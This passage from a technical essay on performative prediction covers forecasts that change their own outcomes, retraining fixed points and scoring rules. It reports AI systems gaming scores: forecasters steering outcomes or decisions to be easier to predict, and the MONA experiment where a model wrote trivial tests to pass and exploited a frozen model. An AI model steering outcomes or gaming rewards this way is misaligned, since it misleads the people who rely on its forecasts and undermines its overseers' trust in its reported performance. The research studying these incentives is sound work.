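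The guarantee also doesn't cover accuracy after publication, since a published forecast of 8 still raises the grown company's profit to 10.4. It doesn't cover next year's questions either. Cases selected this month match this month's other cases, but the world may change before the updated system answers again.

If other forecasters answer the same question, "nobody read the answer" can mean that nobody read this oracle's answer or that nobody read any forecaster's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid users to ask a second oracle a question whose answer was erased. If users did, the first oracle would predict E(F | E₁), the outcome when its own answer is erased, but the users want E(F | E₁, E₂), the outcome when both answers are erased. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that this can happen without anyone breaking the rule, when several groups run their own oracles and independently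 decide at random whether to erase each answer.

Suppose a rival firm's oracle also forecasts the grown company's profit, always answers 8 and has its answer erased one time in ten. In nine out of ten cases where the first firm's answer is erased, the rival's forecast is public and the profit is 10.4. The average label is then 10.16 instead of 8. The first oracle's answer still has no effect on that label, but the label no longer describes a world without forecasts. The commenter suggested that the firms use the same random draw, so that all their answers are erased together.

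### What "the labels came first" leaves out

The argument for offline training is that an answer cannot affect a label that already exists. But old labels are free of influence from earlier answers only if no earlier version of the system was in use when the labelled events took place.

Suppose an earlier version of the model published a profit forecast of 6 in 2024, and the company made 7.8. In 2026 the developers train a new model on that record. The new model cannot change the 7.8, so label independence holds in the strict sense. But the company would have made a different profit if no forecast had been published, so the new model learns an answer that its predecessor's forecast helped produce.

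For language models, such traces are hard to avoid. Thomas and colleagues ran a detector of AI-written text over two of their web collections. The estimated probability that a document was AI-written stayed flat until ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022 and then rose sharply, as did the frequency of phrases associated with language models, such as "rich tapestry". A steady rate of detector mistakes would not produce a jump at that date. Developers who train on web text from 2024 are therefore using some labels that earlier models wrote, even though the text existed before their own model did.

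A system's answers can also influence a label if the labeller has seen them, even when the event is long past. A company's 2019 profit was fixed years ago, but an analyst working through the accounts in 2026 with the model's estimate on the screen might settle a doubtful item to fit that estimate. The relevant date is therefore when the label was written down. Turtel and colleagues guarded against this influence by hiding the forecasts from the model that looked up the outcomes, so the forecasts could not cause any mistakes that model made.

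The developers must also not have used live results to choose the model. Suppose they train three versions on old labels, and chance differences in training leave the versions answering 6, 8 and 14 for the company whose unpublished profit is now 8. They publish each version's forecast in turn and keep the version that proves most accurate:

- Publishing 6 produces a profit of 9.2, for an error of 3.2.
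- Publishing 8 produces a profit of 10.4, for an error of 2.4.
- Publishing 14 produces a profit of 14, for an error of zero.

They keep the version that answers 14, although every version trained only on labels it could not influence. If they had compared the three versions on erased answers, they would have kept the one that answers 8.

Some training methods include this kind of choice by design. In the discussion of Dai's post, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave the example of population-based training, in which developers train many models side by side and repeatedly copy the most successful. He observed that this can explicitly reward performance across episodes, and so encourage a system to look beyond the current question.

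*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) rules out live selection in its proposed design. Developers may choose among checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, only by measures computed from the fixed training set. Outcomes observed after deployment cannot be used in the current training run, but they can be added to the dataset for a later run. The current model therefore gains nothing by influencing those outcomes, but the next model will train on data that reflects any influence the current model had.

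## Where does repeated retraining on influenced outcomes lead?

Suppose developers publish a model's forecasts, train the next model on the outcomes, and publish that model's forecasts too. Each new model then learns from outcomes that earlier models influenced. For the company with F = 6, profit after publication is 4.2 + 0.6 × forecast. The developers first publish a forecast of 6, which they learned from years without forecasts. Every year they refit the model to the latest profit alone, so each new forecast equals the previous year's profit.

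| Year | Published forecast | Resulting profit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 8.88 | 9.53 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 9.53 | 9.92 | 0.39 |
| Eventually | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

The forecast starts 10.5 away from the fixed point, and each yearly refit multiplies that distance by 0.6. After eight refits, the forecast is within 0.1 of the fixed point.

None of these refits rewards the system for raising the profit. When the developers fit the model to 7.8, that figure is already in the accounts, and 7.8 is the answer with the lowest loss. Even so, the forecasts for all 26 companies end up at the fixed point, 1.75 × F, which is 75% above what each company would earn if nobody saw a forecast. A developer who watched only the error would see it fall every year.

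### Stable and optimal predictors

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave this process a general theory and founded the field that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later surveyed. Its central idea is a map from models to data. If people use the model with parameters θ, the resulting questions and outcomes follow a distribution D(θ). In ordinary supervised learning, D(θ) is the same for every θ. For the company, θ can be the forecast itself, and D(θ) is the single outcome 4.2 + 0.6θ.

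The *performative risk* of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here z is a question with its outcome, and ℓ is the loss. The parameters θ appear twice because they determine both the answers and the data used to score them. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has lower performative risk.

A model θ_PS is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest expected loss on data drawn from D(θ_PS). Retraining on this data selects the model with the lowest loss while the data stay fixed, so it returns θ_PS again. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since no other model has a lower loss on the data a stable model produces, even if another model would have a lower loss on the data it would produce itself.

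For the company, 10.5 is both the stable and the optimal forecast. The forecast changes the profit but adds no uncertainty to it, so no forecast can be more accurate than one that comes true. For yes-or-no events, the stable and optimal forecasts can differ, because an event with a probability near 0 or 1 is easier to predict.

Suppose that publishing a probability p gives an event a true probability of 0.6 + 0.2p. This example adapts a biased-coin example from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues. The stable forecast is 0.75, because the event then happens with probability 0.75, and its expected squared error is 0.1875. The optimal forecast, which minimizes that error, is about 0.833. The event then happens with probability 0.767, so the forecast is too high, but its expected squared error is only 0.183. Retraining leads to 0.75 because refitting doesn't account for the gain from making the event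 more certain.

### When retraining converges

The theory's name for retraining is *repeated risk minimisation*. Each round takes the data produced by the current model and finds the model with the lowest expected loss on them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that this converges to a unique stable point, from any starting model, if

ε < γ / β.

The three quantities are:

- **Sensitivity, ε.** This is the most that the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the average distance that data points would have to travel to turn one into the other. For the company, raising the forecast by 1 raises the profit by 0.6, so ε = 0.6.
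- **Strong convexity, γ.** This is a minimum on how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best value. For the squared error of a single forecast, γ = 2.
- **Smoothness, β.** This is the most that the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data move by one unit. For the same squared error, β = 2.

The company meets the condition, since 0.6 is less than 2/2 = 1.

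The proof starts with a change of one unit in the parameters, which moves the data by at most ε. This changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, its lowest point then moves by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is below 1, every refit brings the model closer to the stable point. For the company the ratio is 0.6, and each year the distance to 10.5 shrinks to exactly 0.6 times its previous value.

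Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also showed that the distance between stable and optimal models is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the outcome changes. In the yes-or-no example, L = 1, ε = 0.2 and γ = 2, so the stable and optimal forecasts can differ by at most 0.2. They actually differ by 0.083.

This bound shows that when feedback is weak, a model no longer changed by retraining is close to the most accurate one available. It does not limit how far retraining moves the answers from what would have happened if no answer had been published. For example, the company's stable and optimal forecasts are identical, and both are 4.5 above what it would earn without a forecast.

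The convergence theorem also assumes that developers see outcomes for every kind of case. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that retraining only on observed outcomes can undermine the guarantee.

### When the forecasts run away or alternate

Suppose investors react twice as strongly, so that the profit is 4.2 + 1.2 × forecast. Then ε = 1.2 and the condition fails. Starting from a forecast of 6, successive refits give 11.4, 17.88, 25.66 and so on. A fixed point still exists, at a loss of 21, but every refit moves the forecast further from it. A real company's profits would reach some limit long before they had grown many times over, but the theory doesn't predict that limit.

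Decisions with a cutoff cause a different failure. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. In Wisconsin, the graduation rate jumps at the cutoff. A tiny change in the prediction can therefore change the outcome a lot, which no finite ε allows.

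In an extreme version, every student who gets help graduates, and all others drop out. The school helps everyone whose predicted chance of graduating is one half or less. If the model predicts 0, the student gets help and graduates. The developers refit the model to that outcome, so it predicts 1 for the next student, who gets no help and drops out. After another refit, the model predicts 0 again. Retraining alternates forever between these two forecasts, which are the worst possible. No stable forecast exists, and the optimal forecast is one half.

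Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation of credit scoring. They trained a logistic regression (a simple model that outputs a probability) to predict default, using records of 18,357 borrowers, about 45% of whom had defaulted. Simulated applicants then adjusted three of their ten recorded characteristics, such as the number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. The researchers retrained the model on the adjusted records and repeated the cycle. A parameter, ε, controlled how far applicants could shift their records.

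Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. Taking a single small training step per round instead of doing a full refit was slower but showed the same pattern, although none of the settings met the condition in the theorem for that method. Retraining can therefore converge in particular cases where the theorems don't guarantee it, even though the limit for full refits is the best possible in general.

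The simulation is less informative about influence on labels. Applicants responded to the bank's predictions by changing the characteristics that the model saw, but the labels, which recorded whether each borrower had defaulted, stayed as they were in the original data. The applicants also followed a formula chosen by the researchers, so the experiment can't show how strong the feedback is in real lending.

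### Why ordinary training ignores its own influence

The counterfactual oracle was meant to stop a system from choosing answers for their effects. In 2018 Christiano asked Armstrong whether such an elaborate design was needed, since standard machine learning just fits a function to past cases and applies it to the next one. Armstrong called this standard kind of system a *backward-facing oracle*. It finds the function that best explains the past questions and outcomes, usually with a penalty for complexity, and uses that function to produce its next answer. A forward-looking oracle instead picks the answer with the lowest expected error on the coming outcome, taking into account any change the answer causes in that outcome. In the yes-or-no example, a forward-looking oracle would publish 0.833 and a backward-facing one would settle at 0.75.

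If the question carries no useful information, the backward-facing oracle's answer is the average of all past outcomes. For the company, averaging and refitting to the latest profit alone both converge on 10.5, but averaging does so much more slowly. After ten published forecasts, the answer would be about 9.3 with averaging and 10.47 with refitting.

Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, explain why such training ends at fixed points. Let q be the event's true probability once p is public, so q = 0.6 + 0.2p. The expected squared error is

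q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

A training program uses the slope of the expected error to adjust p. If it treats q as a constant, the slope is 2(p − q), which is zero only when p = q, where the forecast matches the probability that results from it. The full slope has an extra term, 0.2(1 − 2p), because changing p also changes q. At p = 0.75 the extra term is −0.1, so a slightly higher forecast would still reduce the expected error. The two terms cancel at p = 0.833, the forecast that minimizes the expected error.

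An ordinary training program never computes the extra term. It receives the recorded outcome as a 0 or a 1 and treats that number as a constant that doesn't depend on the earlier forecast. A *stop-gradient* is an instruction to treat a quantity as constant in this way. The program doesn't need one here because it has no formula for how readers reacted to the forecast.

Where repeated retraining leads depends on how the program computes its updates. A method that tries various answers and reinforces whichever scores best would reinforce answers partly for their effect on the outcome, because that effect is part of the score.

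Small training steps also converge in some cases where full refits fail. Suppose a high forecast attracts competitors, so that a company's profit is 22 − 1.2 × forecast. The fixed point is 10. Starting from 9, full refits give 11.2, 8.56 and 11.73, overshooting by more each time. If each update moves the forecast only a quarter of the way towards the latest profit, the forecast goes from 9 to 9.55 to 9.80 and settles at 10. Smaller steps don't help the company with overenthusiastic investors, because every step there still leads away from the fixed point.

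A capable model might reach a fixed point without retraining. Treutlein and Hudson imagine a system trained only on historical data, which has learned how the world works and how to report what it believes. Once deployed, it may realise that people will read its answer. If it considers answering 6, it expects a profit of 7.8, so 6 no longer matches its belief. The only answer that does match is 10.5. The system would then give the answer associated with online learning, although all its training labels were independent. A simpler model that had learned only the old profits would keep answering 6.

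Treutlein and Hudson consider an oracle of this kind safer than one that optimises outcomes, because it reports its real beliefs and doesn't choose a fixed point based on its score. They think the safest oracle would predict only things it can't influence.

### How starting data choose the fixed point

When there are several fixed points, the one that retraining reaches depends largely on the early data. In Armstrong's example, publishing a forecast z leads to an outcome of 1.5z − z³, so forecasts of 0, 0.71 and −0.71 all come true. Retraining moves forecasts away from 0, so a small positive starting forecast leads to 0.71 and a small negative one to −0.71.

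A backward-facing oracle can also learn a false pattern that its own answers then confirm. Suppose the first few outcomes in Armstrong's example happen to be positive at even hours and negative at odd hours. The oracle may learn to predict from the hour, answering 0.71 at even hours and −0.71 at odd ones. Each answer comes true, so more data of the same kind would only strengthen the mistake, even though the hour affects the outcome only through the oracle's answers.

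Armstrong at first thought that a backward-facing oracle was very unlikely to learn a manipulative answer. A message that persuaded people to run a program, which then made the message come true, would be a fixed point. But slightly garbled versions of the message wouldn't work, so gradual fitting would have no path towards it. One reader objected that a more capable system might infer that such a message exists without ever having come close to it. Armstrong later dropped the argument because he came to believe that there are smoother routes to manipulation and that every oracle whose answers confirm themselves has problems. The original argument still seems sound for a model that outputs a single profit figure and learns by averaging, but it offers little reassurance about a system that can reason about its readers.

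### Finding a stable point when retraining fails

In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Simon, showed that if outcomes respond to a public forecast without jumps, some forecast will come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain this with a drawing of a square that has the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. Any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. But the proof gives no practical way to find that point when the forecaster doesn't know how people will react.

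Finding a stable model is easy for a single company but can be extremely hard when there are many parameters. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once the feedback exceeds the convergence limit, even slightly, finding an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player in a game gains by deviating alone. Nobody knows an efficient method for that problem. The result holds even for squared error and outcomes that respond linearly, as the company's profits do. We therefore can't expect clever retraining schedules to fix strong feedback in every case.

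Randomisation avoids the difficulty. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) studied cases where forecasts influence outcomes but not the questions people ask. The method starts with an algorithm whose forecasts stay *calibrated* for any sequence of outcomes, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. It then combines the algorithm's successive forecasts into one predictor that answers partly at random. Perdomo proved that this predictor is approximately stable and that the method is efficient even if outcomes change abruptly when a forecast crosses a cutoff.

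A stable predictor can still be a very poor one. Perdomo proved that a perfectly calibrated predictor can have the highest performative risk of all the available models. For example, suppose an event happens with exactly the probability that someone publishes. A forecast of 0.5 is then perfectly calibrated, but its expected squared error is 0.25, the highest of any forecast. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are also perfectly calibrated, and they have no error. Retraining on the outcomes would leave each of these forecasts unchanged.

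Farina and Perdomo removed the restriction to outcomes. They proved that a random mixture of the successive models from any *no-regret* learner is approximately stable, however people respond. A no-regret learner's average loss ends up about as low as that of the best single model on the same outcomes. This comparison treats the outcomes as fixed, so it contains the same stop-gradient as ordinary training.

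Retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest, is a no-regret method for squared error. In the school example, it predicts the average of all earlier outcomes. After an initial prediction of 0, it predicts 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2 and so on, approaching 1/2, and about half of the students get help. No fixed prediction would have done much better on the outcomes that occurred, so the school has no reason to change its method. The mixture also approaches the optimal forecast in this example, but this isn't guaranteed in general.

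Finding a good mixture this way can require deploying many models. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give a method that needs far fewer. Deployments grow roughly with the number of parameters times the logarithm of the required precision, so each tenfold increase in precision adds about the same number of deployments. This matters for a large platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. If the feedback is within the convergence limit, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model.

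These guarantees require a convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with no separate dips. Farina and Perdomo construct a nonconvex loss for which no mixture is even approximately stable. The losses of large neural networks aren't convex in the networks' parameters, so the theorems don't directly cover the language models that people now use as forecasters.

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) takes a different approach to strong feedback. Hardt assumes that each outcome is a *stable signal*, which doesn't depend on the model, plus a multiple of the forecast. For the company, the stable signal is 4.2 and the multiple is 0.6. If the training loss includes a penalty for large forecasts, retraining converges even when the multiple exceeds 1.

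The penalty also changes the answer. With the overenthusiastic investors, a penalty of half the squared forecast makes the forecasts settle at 14. This forecast is stable under retraining but badly wrong, because publishing it produces a profit of 21. If all the companies have the same multiple, the penalised forecasts still rank them correctly by their stable signals. That may be enough for a video site that only needs to decide which videos to show first, but not for an investor. Anagnostides and colleagues similarly warn that extra penalties can destroy the meaningful solutions.

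### What the retraining record can reveal

Under Hardt's assumptions, developers can measure a model's influence from three successive forecasts. The company's forecasts were 6, 7.8 and 8.88, so they rose by 1.8 and then by 1.08. The ratio of the second rise to the first, 1.08/1.8 = 0.6, is the effect of the forecast on the profit. Subtracting 0.6 × 6 from 7.8 gives the stable signal, 4.2. The fixed point is then 4.2/(1 − 0.6) = 10.5, which the developers could publish after two refits instead of continuing to retrain.

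The calculation assumes that nothing else is changing. A company whose profits rose from 7.8 to 8.88 to 9.53 because its market was growing would have the same record. Hardt shows that when the signal or the feedback changes over time, one cannot identify the feedback from successive forecasts without further assumptions.

Experiments can help separate the two explanations. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that replaces some of a model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern and switches the pattern at regular intervals. If certain kinds of case become more or less common depending on the predictions they received, the predictions are probably affecting the data. The test worked well on simulated data, although it raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs where the predictions had no effect. It looks for changes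 in which cases arrive, so it wouldn't detect a forecast that changed only a company's profit.

Even a perfect analysis of the published forecasts would not recover the profit of 6 because, as with Holtman's blank screen, the record contains no example of the developers publishing nothing. The stable signal of 4.2 is instead what the company would earn if they published a forecast of zero, which investors would presumably read as bad news.

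## When does a learning system exploit its influence on the labels?

Repeated retraining raised the forecast for the company with F = 6 from 6 to 10.5, but no round of retraining rewarded the system for raising the profit. Some other ways of training and choosing systems do reward influence. The reward is largest when some outcomes are easier to predict than others, because a system can then lower its error by bringing about the easier ones.

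### A forecast that makes profits steadier

So far, the forecast has determined the company's profit exactly. Suppose instead that the profit also varies by chance, and that a higher published forecast makes it steadier, perhaps because confident lenders help the company through bad months. The average profit after publication is still 4.2 + 0.6 × forecast, and the variance is 10 − 0.64 × forecast. (The formula works only up to a forecast of about 15.6, where the variance reaches zero.)

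The expected squared error of a published forecast f is the squared gap between the average profit and the forecast, plus the variance:

(4.2 − 0.4f)² + 10 − 0.64f.

The slope of this expression is −0.8 × (4.2 − 0.4f) − 0.64, which is zero at f = 12.5.

| Published forecast | Average profit | Squared gap | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 3.24 | 6.16 | 9.40 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 3.28 | 3.28 |
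| 12.5 | 11.7 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 2.64 |

A forecast of 12.5 has the lowest error even though it is too high by 0.8 on average, while 10.5 is exactly right on average. Raising the forecast from 10.5 to 12.5 adds 0.64 to the error by introducing this bias, but removes 1.28 by reducing the variance of the profit. If the forecast did not affect the variance, 10.5 would be the best published answer. An oracle that learned only from erased forecasts would still answer 6.

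Retraining on many companies of this kind still leads to 10.5, because each refit treats the recorded profits, and so their variance, as fixed. To reach 12.5, a training program must account for how its forecasts change the profits. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, built an algorithm that estimates this effect from the differences between successive deployments and adds the missing term to the slope. Whether steering outcomes in this way is desirable depends on who benefits. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that firms with enough influence can use predictive models to steer people towards outcomes that are more profitable for them as firms.

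*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example in which steering would cause deaths. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Patients of a certain type die 90% of the time without the extra care and 20% with it. The best-scoring forecast for them is 70%, the highest figure that does not trigger the extra care. Its expected squared error is 0.13, while every forecast that triggers the care has an expected squared error above 0.41.

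### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually wrong

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies a forecaster that knows how its report will change the outcome and makes the report with the best expected score. The paper calls a report honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that the reported probability is correct once the report has had its effect. It proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with a single fixed point where some other report scores better. It also proves that if the readers' reactions are drawn at random from a suitably smooth family, the chance that a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 has the best score is zero.

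In the company example, moving the forecast a distance d above 10.5 opens a gap of 0.4d, which adds 0.16d² to the error, and reduces the variance by 0.64d. When d is small enough, the reduction outweighs the addition, because the reduction is proportional to d and the addition to d². This would still be true if the effect on the variance were much weaker, but the best forecast would be closer to 10.5.

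For yes-or-no events, the size of the error follows from the general formula for proper scoring rules, S = g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o). Let α be the change in the event's true probability for each unit of change in the forecast o. Setting the slope of the expected score to zero gives the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true probability:

α × g′(o) / g″(o),

where g″ is the rate at which the slope g′ changes. For squared error, g(o) = o² − o, so the gap is α × (o − ½) and can never exceed half of α. In the earlier example, where publishing p gave the event a probability of 0.6 + 0.2p, the best-scoring forecast was 0.833, and the formula gives its gap as 0.2 × 0.333 = 0.067. Dividing by 1 − α gives its distance from the fixed point, 0.083. Oesterheld and colleagues prove upper bounds of the same form for any number of outcomes and for reactions that don't follow a straight line. The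 bound on the distance requires an influence below 1.

According to the formula, we can shrink the gap by choosing a g whose slope is small compared with the rate at which the slope changes. With g(o) = e^(Ko), the gap is α/K everywhere. If K = 20, the best-scoring forecast in the example falls to 0.7625, and the true probability is 0.7525. Oesterheld and colleagues use such exponential rules to prove that, for yes-or-no events with a known limit on the forecast's influence, some scoring rule brings the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the true probability.

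Such rules are hard to use. With K = 20, a small error near 0.75 is penalized about 22,000 times as heavily as the same error near 0.25, so training on this rule would give a model almost no incentive to learn about unlikely events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of accuracy has stakes that vary exponentially. For more than two outcomes, they prove that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the influence is weak, the remaining error is at least proportional to the influence.

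They also ran simulations with squared error. For yes-or-no events and moderate influence, the worst errors they found were as large as the bounds allow. For events with five possible outcomes, they generated 1,000 random reactions, 948 of which gave a result in time. Across those 948, the best-scoring report differed from the true probabilities by an average of 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. In these simulations, a change in the forecast could typically move the true probabilities by more than half as much. Few public forecasts have that much influence, so the average is a poor guide to the errors to expect in practice.

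When several forecasts would come true, the scoring rule also favours some of them over others. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Under their formula for the readers' reactions, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true. But if the AI were scored by squared error and cared only about its score, it would report 100%. That report raises the probability of a run to about 95% and has an expected error of 0.054, while every report below 50% has an expected error of at least about 0.078.

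Another remedy is to change the score. Only the variance part of the squared error rewards steering, so *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij) proposes estimating only the other part, the squared gap between the expected outcome and the forecast. If several similar companies receive the same forecast, one can take the squared difference between their average profit and the forecast, then subtract the sample variance divided by the number of companies. The expected value of this score is the squared gap, which is 0 for a forecast of 10.5 and 0.64 for 12.5. The method needs at least two outcomes for each forecast, so it can't score a prediction about a single election. The forecast also still influences the profit, since 10.5 is far above the profit of 6 expected when no forecast is published.

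### Forecasters that compete

Many forecasts affect outcomes only through someone's decision. A manager choosing between two projects could avoid the problem by asking for a separate forecast for each, but the forecaster can then influence the choice. Suppose the first project has a 50% chance of success and the second 25%, and the manager picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.25 on the first project. If it reports 20% for the first project and 25% for the second, the manager picks the second, and the expected error falls to 0.1875. Nobody discovers the false forecast, because the first project never goes ahead.

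Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem with a single forecaster if the manager always takes the option that looks best. Hudson solves it by using two or more forecasters and giving each its own score minus the average of the others' scores. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the manager towards the predictable project, because doing so improves every forecaster's score equally.

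In the same example, suppose one forecaster reports 20% for the first project, the other honestly reports 50%, and the manager relies on the more favourable forecast for each project. The first project goes ahead. The dishonest forecaster's expected error is 0.34 and its rival's is 0.25, so its expected score is −0.09. It would have scored zero by reporting honestly. Hudson proves that the manager takes the best option in every equilibrium, and that only a zero-sum score of this form can achieve this while treating all outcomes alike.

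The proof assumes that the forecasters all know the same true probabilities and that the manager follows a suitable decision rule. The options must also be specific enough, because a forecaster asked only about restaurants could still influence which meal the diner orders. The design is poorly suited to public profit forecasts, which would have to be conditional on how thousands of investors react.

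Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes, and let the training program account for how forecasts changed the decision. Without competition, the models became more accurate about the actions that the simulated decision-maker took but much less accurate about the others, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, the decision-maker's results kept improving, as did accuracy across all the actions. In a variant where each model competed against an identical copy of itself, the updates were nearly the same as those from treating the decision as fixed, which ordinary training on recorded outcomes already does.

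### Tests of which algorithms respond to the incentive

The results on scoring rules describe a forecaster that takes its influence into account, which a trained system may not do. Krueger and colleagues therefore separate the incentive from the response to it. An incentive that is *present*, as defined earlier, is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would pick up the rewarded behaviour more often than chance given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. For the company with steadier profits, the incentive to publish 12.5 is present but hidden from a program that refits to recorded profits.

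Two small tests published in 2020 check whether an algorithm keeps such an incentive hidden. In one, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended answer is 0 for each. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance in the next round. That prediction adds at least 0.25 to the error in the current round but lowers the error in the next round.

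The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the present round, but cooperating raises the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers set the program to count only the present reward, so it passes the test if it defects.

Plain gradient training passed both tests. Large populations often failed when the researchers added population-based training, which in their version replaced the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20% at regular intervals. Each learner still adjusted only to its present error or reward, but the copying step favoured learners that had made their own later rounds easier.

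Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals. They happened even when copying followed every round, which leaves little time for an investment to pay off. This is likely because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it is already receiving the higher reward when the comparison is made.

A similar correlation can mislead a single learner. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it. In three of five runs of the prisoner's dilemma test, a Q-learner that counted only the present reward cooperated 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so its rewards for cooperating came mostly from rounds after cooperation, where the reward was 0, and its rewards for defecting came mostly from rounds after defection, where the reward was −½. In a larger set that included those five runs, 10 of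 30 failed. All of them started with cooperation as the previous move and an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without this starting point, the Q-learner always learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. A small neural network learned to predict their clicks. Adding population-based training made the network accurate sooner, but also made users' interests drift further and the mix of users change faster. Some drift was inevitable because the researchers built it into the simulation. Compared with other networks of the same accuracy, networks trained with population-based training caused more drift when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below.

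Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that another learner receives the benefit of its influence. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of plain training, although small populations with copying after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It had no clear effect on drift in the recommender, where the environment copies came to contain different users and a learner moved between them had to predict a different audience each time.

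### Experiments with language models

More recent experiments have found similar behaviour in much larger systems. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on programming problems in two steps. The model first wrote test cases and received a reward if they were valid and correct. It then wrote the program and received a reward for passing its own tests, so it was writing some of the labels for its own later answer.

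Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with rewards from the second, so it rewards tests that are easy to pass. The model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as sets in which every test had the same expected output. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. When they credited each step only with its immediate reward, the model earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary coding models would do this, because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave it room to improve.

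The short-sighted method removes only the incentive for influence that spans several steps. The model could still cheat within the second step by writing a program that simply returns the expected outputs. In a separate task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model finish the job after the first step and used the result as the reward for that step. The trained model then learned to exploit the frozen one. Looking only one step ahead no longer prevented this, because the reward for the first step depended on what followed from it.

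Plain training can also strengthen a model's influence on its labels without taking that influence into account. Some methods train a language model on mathematics problems without an answer key. The model answers each question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and the program rewards the attempts that agree with it. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) treats self-improving language models as a case of performative prediction because they help produce their own supervision.

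Suppose the model answers 15 in 60% of its attempts and the correct 12 in 40%. 15 will usually win the majority vote, so training makes it more common and so more likely to win the next vote. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding agreement with the model's favourite answer drives the probability of that answer to 1, whether or not it is correct. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the share of questions on which the majority is wrong rises sharply with difficulty.

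*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on hard competition problems. Almost all the majority labels were wrong. During training, the share of attempts that gave the most common answer rose towards 100%, while accuracy fell to zero.

These results limit what one can conclude from plain gradient training passing the 2020 tests. In those tests, influence hurt performance in the present round and helped only later, so a program optimized only for the present round moved away from it. In majority voting, agreeing with the majority helps immediately, and each update happens to push the next label in the same direction.

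Voting still often works, because the majority is right on many questions. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes training that improves at first and collapses later. Safeguards such as filtering out uncertain labels help, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that success depends on whether the label errors across a batch of questions share a common direction, because each update combines many questions.

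### Which outcomes does each selection step compare?

*Outer-loop selection* means choosing among trained models, settings or checkpoints by how well they perform over time. Population-based training automates this, but developers also do it by hand. For example, a firm might test three versions that answer 6, 10.5 and 12.5, each on a separate group of companies with steadier profits. If the groups are large enough, the version that answers 12.5 will have the best live accuracy, and the firm will keep it.

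Detecting the small advantage of 12.5 over 10.5 takes a fairly large number of companies, because chance variation hides it. If profits follow a normal distribution, the difference reaches two standard errors with about 340 companies in each group. An analyst following a dozen companies would not notice it. An online service that runs such tests on millions of users could detect much weaker influence, and so select for it.

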